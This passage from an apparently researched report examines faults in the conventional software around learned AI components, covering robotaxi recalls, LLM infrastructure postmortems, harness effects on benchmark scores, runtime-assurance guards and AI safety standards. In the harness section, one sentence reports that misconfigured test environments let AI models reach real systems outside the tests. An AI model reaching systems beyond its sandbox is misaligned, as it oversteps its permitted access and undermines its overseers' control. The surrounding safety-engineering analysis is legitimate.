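The most informative source is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed for 3,067 of its driverless cars. Waymo had for some time used a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights sometimes drove on because the software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Police issued 12 citations, but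 no collisions occurred.

Waymo does not say which of these components are learned. The prediction method probably is, and the feature that reacts to it may be conventional. Either way, the fault was in how the two interacted, because an existing feature misbehaved when its input changed. A process that screens only changed code could have skipped this feature.

Waymo updated its cars to prioritize staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way, and the whole fleet had the update by 17 November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA later opened an investigation into the recall because most of the incidents had occurred after the remedy date, so the update may not have been enough. Other faults may also make the cars pass school buses, or Waymo's explanation may have been incomplete.

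Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles after a collision in Las Vegas in April 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a fault that could occur above 40 mph when another car edged out of a driveway and then stopped. The Zoox software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue, and plan its own path accordingly. The wrong prediction probably came from a learned core, but the planner decided how to act on it and needed the confidence to be accurate. No one was hurt, and Zoox confirmed the cause within three days.

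One symptom can also have causes in several parts of a system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 332 Zoox vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. Zoox found 62 instances between August and December 2025 and gave several causes:

- The software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, which was probably a fault in the learned core.
- The route changed unexpectedly, which suggests a fault in the wrapper, since route planning is usually conventional.
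- The vehicle made poor attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. This could involve either part, depending on how Zoox built its planner.

Reports that leave the cause blank can still contain clues. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a Waymo car that detected flood water it might not be able to cross, but slowed down instead of stopping. Since the car detected the water, the fault was probably in how the system responded. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) attributes a Zoox recall to software that might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, which suggests a perception fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that its cars entered freeway construction zones because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. That wording doesn't show how many incidents each cause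 accounted for.

A later recall may involve a fault in keeping track of state over time. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo's public explanation does not identify the cause in the software.

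Better reporting would make recalls much more useful to analysts. Of eight reports that Waymo and Zoox filed in 2025 and 2026, only three fill in the entry for the cause. Two are the Zoox reports with stated causes, and the third is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which concerns Zoox vehicles that could start moving while a person lay beside them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on Waymo cars that hit chains and gates, the entry is "NR", for "not reported".

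### Bugs in open-source driving software

Researchers can examine bugs directly if the developers publish their code. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises two early studies. In 2020, Garcia and colleagues used developers' changes to the code to analyse 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. They identified 13 root causes, including faults in algorithms, data and memory, along with 20 symptoms and 18 affected components.

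This study is now mainly of historical interest because the software has changed. Its categories also don't separate the core from the wrapper. A bug in "perception", for example, might be in a neural network or in the code that resizes its images.

The other study, by Tang and colleagues, comes closer to separating them. They collected 235 bugs in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and gave the neural network its own category. Bugs in the interface with different models of car were the largest group, at 31%. Another 26% were in planning and control.

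The interface bugs are the clearest evidence here of faults in conventional code. OpenPilot has to work with cars from many manufacturers, so existing code has to run in a new environment each time a model is added. Connecting the lookout's tracker to a different radar poses the same problem. The planning and control bugs are harder to attribute to conventional or learned code, since developers may use training for planning too.

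### Defects in language-model applications

Applications built on language models have a different structure, but they also contain a lot of conventional code. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (2024) examined 100 projects from the code-sharing site GitHub that used a language model with retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The researchers found 546 defects and grouped them into 18 patterns. 77% of the projects had more than three types of defect.

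The researchers located the defects in four parts of the applications: the code that builds prompts and calls the model, the database used to find documents, the rest of the application, and the system that runs everything. All four are outside the learned core. However, the researchers were looking for integration defects, so their results can't show whether the core or the wrapper has more faults. Integration defects were common in these projects, and the researchers report that simple code changes could fix many of them.

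Some of these faults are difficult to assign to one side. *LIDL* (2026), which presents a tool for locating them, argues that they often arise from interactions between code and model and not from errors in the code alone. Its categories include several jobs of the wrapper:

- Interface management covers inputs that exceed the model's limits and outputs that don't have the structure the code expects.
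- Tool integration covers calls to other programs, for example with the wrong parameters. Mistakes here are especially important in agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions.
- System management covers access rights, configuration and limits on computing resources.

A wrongly configured access key is a fault in the wrapper, whatever the model does. An unexpected output structure is usually a connection fault, since the code may work correctly with the structure it was built for. Either the model or the code can introduce an error in the parameters of a tool call, because the model often proposes them and the code passes them on. One of *LIDL*'s example cases is a tool integration defect in CAMEL, a framework for building agents. The categories alone don't show how common each fault is.

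### Faults at Anthropic and OpenAI

Large companies have more staff and more tests than the small projects on GitHub, but faults in their conventional code have also degraded their models' answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software that runs its Claude language models. Anthropic attributes the problem entirely to infrastructure, which is outside the learned core.

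The first fault was in the code that sends each request to a server. From 5 August 2025, this code wrongly sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for very long texts. At first this affected only 0.8% of the model's requests, but the share rose after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread the load between servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers.

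Some users were affected more than the averages suggest, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one misdirected message. Reviewers who screened changes only by how familiar they were would probably have paid little attention to the load-balancing change.

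On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers. The error sometimes gave a high probability to text that should have been rare, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third fault was in how the system chose tokens, which are words or parts of words. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and conventional code then picks one of the more likely tokens at random. In Anthropic's system, some steps of this process used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens as the most likely, and the code sometimes dropped the most likely token altogether.

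Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the difference in precision and took out the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding another bug in a fast approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain settings and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behavior could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

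The workaround was conventional code, and nobody knew everything it did. Removing it looked reasonable because its stated purpose no longer applied. Analysts who review the removal of old code therefore need to check what else depends on it.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked samples by hand and released changes to small groups first. It concluded that its evaluations had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The learned core had compensated for errors in the conventional code, which made them harder to find.

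Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. This was a deliberate decision that users disliked, and Anthropic reversed it in April.
- On 26 March, it introduced code to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the code kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
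- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made Claude worse at coding.

The reasoning bug was a fault in how the wrapper kept state over time. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. When Anthropic later used its models to review the faulty changes, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 had access to the other code it needed for context, which reviewers of a single component often lack.

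The length limit was a connection fault, because the sentence was harmless as text and its effect depended on how the model responded to it. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. When engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing instructions one at a time, one test showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) reports that the original tests were too narrow to detect a drop of that size, and that many staff used different versions of the program from the public. A user, Stella Laurenzo, had also noticed the decline. She analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away, although Anthropic did not confirm all her claims.

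In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that OpenAI's Codex team found no single large fault to explain users' complaints about Codex, its coding assistant. The team did find a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The bug could make an answer switch languages mid-sentence, and it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware also performed slightly worse, and answers got worse when the software repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space.

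The Codex team may have missed a fault in security code that runs as the program starts. johnzfitch, a user, reports in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that the fault was in every affected release from 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings, and that nobody identified it until January 2026. This is one user's account, so it is weaker evidence than the companies' reports. If it is right, the team missed the fault even though it had assigned some of its best engineers to the investigation. Conventional start-up code is easy to overlook when people are complaining about a model.

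### When the wrapper changes what a model can do

The software that connects a language model to a task, which developers often call a harness, gives the model its inputs, stores information between steps and carries out the model's actions. A harness can affect risk even if it contains no mistakes, because it partly determines what the model can do.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two harnesses for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score measures how efficiently a model solves them relative to people. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize tested each harness at different levels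 of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. These scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in Standard. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

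OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed how the harness handled memory. The official version discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its main point.

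The Claude Code bug and ARC Prize's official harness both discarded earlier reasoning, though the harness did so deliberately. ARC Prize has a good reason for this design, because a simple harness gives models from different companies the same conditions. But a low score in that harness is a poor guide to what the model could do in a product that preserves its reasoning.

A model that failed at long tasks in analysts' tests might succeed after a developer changes only the code that stores its reasoning, so a hazard the analysts dismissed because of those failures could return. New versions of the wrapper, the conventional code around the model, therefore need screening for what they enable as well as for faults. Test environments also need screening, since misconfigured ones let AI models reach real systems outside the tests in several incidents in 2026.

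### From defect counts to risk

A count of defects does not measure risk, because it gives every defect the same weight. The rule that discarded the pedestrian's history in Tempe would count as one defect, and so would a bug that added two extra line breaks to some Codex requests, which the Codex team concluded had no effect on the model's performance.

Defect counts also depend on how much code there is. Sculley and colleagues estimate that glue code could make up at least 95% of a mature machine learning system. If defects were spread evenly, glue code would then contain at least 95% of them, despite being no worse than the rest. To decide where to spend their time, analysts would need to know how much harm an hour of work on each part could prevent, which none of these studies measures.

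The published evidence may also exaggerate the share of faults in conventional code, because those faults are easier to identify. An investigator can point to the rule that delayed Uber's brakes. If a neural network misses a pedestrian, there may be no particular line to correct, and developers may retrain it without recording a bug. There is also an opposite bias, because people who see a bad answer from a language model are likely to blame the model, as some of Anthropic's users did when they suspected the company of deliberately reducing quality.

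Public repositories also differ from certified products. Developers of railway signalling must follow stricter procedures than most GitHub projects do, which should remove many simple mistakes such as missing input checks. It is less clear that those procedures would remove connection faults, because these can lie in the requirements, as with the Mars Polar Lander.

The most useful evidence would compare components that analysts screened out with similar ones they analysed fully, and count the serious hazards later found in each group. No published study appears to do this for AI systems. Such a comparison would be difficult because companies rarely publish their screening decisions, and analysts screen out the components they expect to be safer. A lower accident rate among screened-out components could therefore mean that the screening works or that those components were less dangerous to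 begin with.

A company could address this problem by using its own records to choose some screened-out components at random and analysing them fully. If it found no serious hazards in 60 components, the 3/t calculation would give 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 20 of the others contained a serious hazard that such an analysis could find. The company would learn whether its exemption was missing hazards before an accident revealed them.

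## When can conventional software contain a learned model's errors?

Developers can't find every fault in a learned core before a ship sails, but they may be able to stop its errors from doing harm. In the Therac-20, protective hardware cut off the beam when the software chose a dangerous setting. A conventional software guard can protect against a learned core's errors in the same way, by checking its output and replacing any command that would lead to danger. According to *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2020 slide deck from the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, a learned component may still contain surprises, but the architecture around it ensures that they do not affect safety. This protection is the best argument for relying on conventional software in an AI system, but it works only if the guard can detect the danger independently of the core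 and in time to prevent it.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies it to systems with learned components, describes three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. They work as follows:

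1. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If the safe controller could still keep the system out of danger from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

The safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. On a ship, the safe controller might only slow the ship and turn it away from land, which is much easier to verify than controlling a whole voyage.

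Runtime assurance is the general name for such methods. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out a version for drones. It adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor and the fallback use them. If a compass reading arrives as a 32-bit number, for example, the input manager marks anything outside 0 to 360 degrees as invalid. It also checks whether separate measurements are consistent. A switch ensures that exactly one controller flies the drone at any time.

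The standard uses two limits. When the system crosses the inner one, the fallback takes over, and the space before the outer limit gives it room to work. If the system crosses the outer limit, the guard has failed. Designers must also calculate the guard's coverage, meaning the situations in which some monitor can detect the problem and some fallback can deal with it:

coverage = (situations the monitors can handle) ∩ (situations the fallbacks can handle)

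The system may rely on the guard only within this coverage. Suppose a ship's guard has a monitor that can detect other vessels in fog and a fallback that stops the engines. In a narrow channel, a stopped ship could drift aground, so the guard provides no coverage there even though its monitor works perfectly.

ASTM also applies this treatment to software other than learned models. One of its examples of an untrusted function is a car component with mature software and a long service history whose maker cannot show that it meets aviation rules. Despite the component's good record in cars, the guard has to contain its errors just as it would contain a neural network's.

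Engineers disagree about how thoroughly to verify the fallback in advance. The usual view is that it should be verified completely, because the system's safety depends on it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, argue that checks during operation can replace this verification. Their system always keeps a backup plan that has passed a safety check, and replaces it only with another plan that passes. The fallback can then be a neural network too, but the system's safety depends on the code that checks the plans.

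They also differ on what should happen after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design, the safe controller keeps control permanently. The paper's design can return control to the neural network and retrain it after a mistake. ASTM also allows control to return, but advises designers to prevent frequent switching.

Engineers need not verify a guard again after changing the main controller, because the guard's proof makes no assumptions about that controller (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). This is an important advantage when developers retrain a model. Engineers would not have to redo the analysis of such a guard for a new detector, although they do have to redo it for the lookout's tracker. But if the guard misses even a small share of errors, a worse detector will still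 cause more accidents. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

### Separating the guard from other software

A guard is of little use if the program it checks can overwrite the guard's memory or take all of its processor time. Partitioning prevents this by having the operating system or the hardware limit each program to a fixed area of memory and a fixed share of the processor. ASTM recommends partitioning, but the main text of the standard does not specify how to do it.

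IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, allows part of a program to be treated less strictly than the whole only if the parts are segregated. The standard assigns software to class A, B or C according to the harm it could contribute to, with class C covering death and serious injury. If a manufacturer divides a class C program into smaller items, each item is also class C unless the manufacturer documents a reason for a lower class, including how the items are segregated from one another. For class C software, the manufacturer must also state how it ensures that any segregation needed to control risk is effective. The standard gives the example of running items on different processors that share no resources.

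This would suit the lookout's logger. If the logger had its own processor and disk, analysts could treat it lightly, but they would have to examine the separation more carefully because the lighter treatment depends on it.

However, separation does not protect against wrong data that arrive by a permitted route. If the detector draws a box in the wrong place, the tracker will receive it like any other, even if the two programs run on separate computers.

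### The limits a guard enforces

Engineers have to describe the danger in terms that a computer can measure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that fly in formation at the same height and must stay at least 30 metres apart. If their positions are (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the rule is

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) − 30 ≥ 0

The formula is easy to write once someone has decided that the guard should check distance. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) uses a hazard analysis of a neural-network autopilot for formation flight to identify the constraints that a guard should enforce. A guard therefore doesn't replace the hazard analysis, because nobody will write a rule for a danger that the analysts overlooked.

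A system can also obey a rule and still be certain to break it. In another of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It hasn't hit the wall, but no braking can prevent it from doing so. If the car's speed is v, its braking deceleration is a and the guard takes τ seconds to react, the guard must act while the distance to the wall is still at least

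d = vτ + v²/(2a)

A vehicle travelling at 100 mph needs about 147 metres to stop if it decelerates at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

The guard has to act before a collision is certain, so it will sometimes intervene when the main controller would have avoided the danger. Uber added its one-second delay because it worried about such unnecessary braking. A well-designed guard may not need to act very early. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports tests on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network, in which control switched from a neural network to the fallback only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. A real network might need a larger margin, because its equipment won't match the simulation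 exactly.

The fallback also has to be safe in every situation where it might take over. The lookout's limiter falls back on the ship's present course, which is reasonable in open water but not if another ship is straight ahead.

### The lookout's limiter and alarm rule

The limiter can enforce its 30-degree limit on each course change no matter what the detector reports. However, six accepted changes of 30 degrees in the same direction would turn the ship around. To enforce a maximum rate of turn, the limiter would have to record the ship's recent headings and their times, using a compass and a clock. Neither depends on the detector, so a simple guard can still enforce this limit.

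The alarm rule has a different problem, because it depends on the tracker for information about other ships. If the detector misses a ship, there is no track, and the rule has nothing to calculate. Even if engineers proved that the rule handles every track correctly, it would not warn of a collision with the missed ship.

Simple guards are therefore best at enforcing limits on the ship's own movements, such as its speed, rate of turn or distance from a charted rock, because they can measure these without the learned core. A guard against collisions with other vessels needs its own way to detect them. The developer could keep the older lookout's radar and have the guard sound the alarm whenever the radar detects a ship on a collision course, whether or not the camera does.

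Even this guard would not contain every error. For example, a turn of 20 degrees is within the limiter's range but could point the ship towards a small boat that neither the camera nor the radar has detected.

### When the guard and the model fail together

Suppose the learned detector makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses 1% of these errors. If the guard is no more likely to miss one kind of error than another, the rate of dangerous errors that get past it is

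10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one in 100,000 hours. Now suppose that 10% of the errors come from a fault in a sensor that the detector and the guard share, and that the guard always misses these. It still misses 1% of the rest, so the rate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

This is about eleven times worse. Fifty ships that each spend 6,000 hours a year at sea would have about 33 uncontained errors a year instead of three.

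All these figures are invented, but changing them shows where engineers should direct their effort.

| Errors with a shared cause | Guard misses 1% of the others | Guard misses 0.1% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |

Improving a guard so that it misses a tenth as many errors reduces the rate of uncaught errors by 90% if the model and the guard never fail from the same cause, but by only 7% if 10% of the model's errors have a cause that also makes the guard fail. In the second case, the developer would gain much more by giving the guard its own sensor.

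The right figure for the shared causes is hard to find. For redundant hardware, IEC 61508 lets engineers estimate a similar share, known as the beta factor, by scoring how well they have separated the parts. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem in the lookout. If testers insert false detections while all the sensors are working, they will measure only the 1% of errors that the guard misses, not the other 10%. They also need to block the camera, shift the clock and cut the power, and then check both the detector and the guard.

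Separate sensors do not guarantee independence either. If the radar guard uses the same tracker code as the camera system, one programming mistake could disable both, as happened with the two inertial reference units on Ariane 5. Writing a second tracker would help, but possibly less than expected. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people separately wrote programs to the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input much more often than if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others. A small fibreglass boat in high waves, for instance, is hard to see in an image and gives a weak radar echo.

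A shared cause can also end an exemption from analysis. The FAA exempts certain single failures in aircraft brakes from its general safety requirements because a separate rule already limits their effect on stopping distance. But the general requirements apply if a broken hydraulic line in the brakes also affects the ground spoilers, which are wing panels that help slow the aircraft after landing.

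### Evidence from flight

The guard with the longest record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter aircraft. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then took control and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

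An article from the U.S. Air Force reports that tests completed in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/t calculation, with recoveries in place of hours, this supports a failure probability below about one in 560 with 95% confidence, provided that the test dives were typical of real ones. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 and claims that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. These rescues are good evidence that the system works in service, but they do not show how often it failed to act or acted unnecessarily. The system was still in use in March 2026, when the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed a technician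 working on its components.

Auto GCAS has a relatively easy task, because the ground doesn't move and the system can carry a map of it. It also guards human pilots, who rarely fly towards the ground by mistake. If a human pilot needed rescuing once in 100,000 hours and a learned autopilot once in 1,000, the autopilot would crash 100 times as often with the same guard.

A more recent guard works closer to the limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on a modified F-16 during five flights in September 2024. Instead of switching suddenly, it mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

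command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Here λ = e^(−βh), where h measures the remaining safety margin and β sets how gradually the guard intervenes. As the aircraft approaches the limit, λ rises from close to zero, where the pilot flies normally, to one, where the backup has full control. Engineers need a model of the aircraft to calculate h, but they don't need to verify the pilot's behaviour.

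The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and Singletary and colleagues report that the guard succeeded in all 14 tests. Fourteen successes are too few to show high reliability, since a guard that fails one time in six would have about an 8% chance of passing them all. Singletary also runs a company that develops such technology. Still, the tests exposed a problem that matters for the lookout. The guard capped commands at 4 g, much as the limiter caps course changes at 30 degrees, but the measured g-force exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's controls respond in a more complicated way than in the model. A ship can also swing past its ordered course, so a proof that the limiter never orders a change of more than 30 degrees doesn't show that the ship never turns further. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the limit or using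 a better model.

There is less evidence on guards for learned models. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides from Collins Aerospace, describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which software chooses between plans from a neural-network planner and a backup planner. The team also tried a deliberately defective network, which is a direct way to test whether a guard can contain a bad model. The slides give no numerical results. They show that the system's inputs include ADS-B, a signal in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. If the system had no other source for the other aircraft's position, a fault in that signal could cause errors in both planners and the selector, and testing a defective network would not reveal this.

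The same slides report a mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network turned away correctly from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but in one case it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A guard with its own measurement of distance could catch that error, although it might have very little time at that range.

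### Which parts need more analysis

With a good guard, analysts can justify less scrutiny of some of the code around the model. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that engineers can leave routine data preparation, such as normalisation, inside the untrusted function's boundary, where the requirements are lower. Any processing that the guard depends on needs high assurance, perhaps in a separate component. If the lookout had a radar guard that could prevent every serious collision, the code that resizes the lookout's images could get a lighter analysis. But if the guard used the same resized images, that code would need as much analysis as the guard.

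The guard needs more analysis than its size suggests. ASTM advises designers to base the guard's level of assurance on the hazard that would result if the untrusted function failed. If the developer claims that the ship is safe because the lookout's limiter contains the detector's errors, a fault in the limiter could be as serious as the collision it is supposed to prevent. Analysts then have to check the limiter's sensors, timing, fallback and separation from the other software, as well as its code. Under a screening rule based on familiar technology, the limiter might instead be among the first parts they set aside.

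They also have to consider what happens when the guard acts by mistake. A false sensor reading set off MCAS on the 737 MAX. Similarly, a ship's guard that turns to avoid a false radar echo could cause a collision, even if the learned detector was working perfectly.

A guard that decides whether to turn for another vessel may have to predict, from uncertain measurements, what that vessel will do. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* warns that such decision logic may itself be a complex function, possibly a learned one, which would make the guarded system at least as hard to assure as the function being guarded.

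## How do safety methods written for AI treat the conventional parts?

Safety methods written for AI treat conventional software in two main ways. Several standards divide an AI system and apply new rules to the part that contains the learned core and existing software standards to the rest. Other methods follow each function or command through the whole system, whichever technology performs it. Dividing the system usually takes less work, but it can miss hazards that arise from how the parts interact.

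### Standards that divide the system

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies its new guidance to a "machine-learning constituent", a defined group of hardware and software items, at least one of which contains a learned model. Developers have to specify the conditions in which the constituent will operate, manage its training data, and verify the trained model again after they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. They follow existing standards for aviation software and electronics outside the constituent.

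A constituent can also include conventional code that prepares the model's inputs or processes its outputs. If the lookout were an aircraft system, its developer could group the image resizing and the confidence threshold with the detector and verify all three together. The tracker and the alarm rule could remain ordinary software. The tracker would still need steady labels, so the constituent's requirements would have to specify them.

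EASA published its first rule proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, were then still drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard on how to develop and approve aviation products that contain machine learning. The draft standard uses the same basic unit as EASA's proposal, so an aircraft maker would separate the AI parts from the conventional parts in much the same way under either document.

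For other industries, ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. They are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify the properties that the technology needs and methods to achieve them. For class III, engineers can't yet do this. A small decision tree that engineers can read in full might be class I, while the lookout's detector would be class II at best.

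The report also sorts AI by how a system uses it. The examples here are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function, and can make its decisions automatically | The detector, if its output can turn the ship |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model that warns staff of a dirty camera lens |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions about the function | A coding assistant that rewrites the tracker |
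| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The detector, if a separate radar guard provides the protection |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | A model that sorts the crew's photographs on its own computer |

At level C, a poor detector could still make the guard act more often. Level D exempts AI that can't affect the safety function. To claim this exemption, a developer needs evidence that the AI's separation from the safety function works, and most of that evidence concerns conventional software and hardware.

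TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC began a three-part successor, TS 22440, to supply requirements, guidance and worked examples. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI elements, while ISO 26262 still governs the conventional electronics and software. Where the two documents meet, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI from the hazards of the whole vehicle, then use evidence to argue that the AI meets them.

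These documents all depend on stating the conditions in which the learned part may operate, which helps only if something on board can detect when those conditions no longer hold. The National Academies warn that if this check relies on a learned component, it will make errors of its own. Suppose the lookout may operate only in good visibility, and a second neural network judges the visibility from the same camera images. In thin fog, the lookout could miss a ship while the second network reports clear weather. A separate visibility sensor would be safer, although it would add another conventional part to analyse.

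### Why safety levels do not carry over to the model

Standards for conventional software usually express how much care a component needs as a level, such as the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that engineers can't simply assign such levels to learned models.

Engineers reach a higher safety level for conventional software by using more rigorous methods, such as static analysis (examining code without running it), formal verification and comprehensive testing. Many of these methods don't work on learned models, and equivalents are still missing or unfinished. Even with better methods, a model's design would determine only how it learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf also points out that engineers can't easily set a tolerable risk for failures they can't yet quantify.

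Like Leveson and Thomas, she objects to relying on failure modes and effects analysis, because it can miss failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

Khlaaf does not conclude that the conventional code matters less. In one of her example hazards, a calculation error in an autonomous vehicle produces the special value "not a number", which spreads to the speed limit in the planning software, and the vehicle accelerates out of control. Rigorous development of the surrounding software is meant to prevent such faults.

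If Khlaaf is right, a safety level for the wrapper can be correct and still reveal little about the system. Suppose the lookout's conventional software fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, its detector makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and nothing contains the detector's errors. The combined rate is

10⁻³ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻³ per hour

Making the conventional software ten times as reliable would reduce the total by less than a hundredth of one percent. The developer would gain more by using conventional software to contain the detector's errors.

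Khlaaf considers methods that assess the whole system a better starting point, and recommends the US military standard MIL-STD-882E in particular. She would also have analysts define the application, the users and the operating conditions before they assess any risk, much as aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. She considers it unproductive to assess a general-purpose AI model for every conceivable task.

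### Ranking software by what it controls

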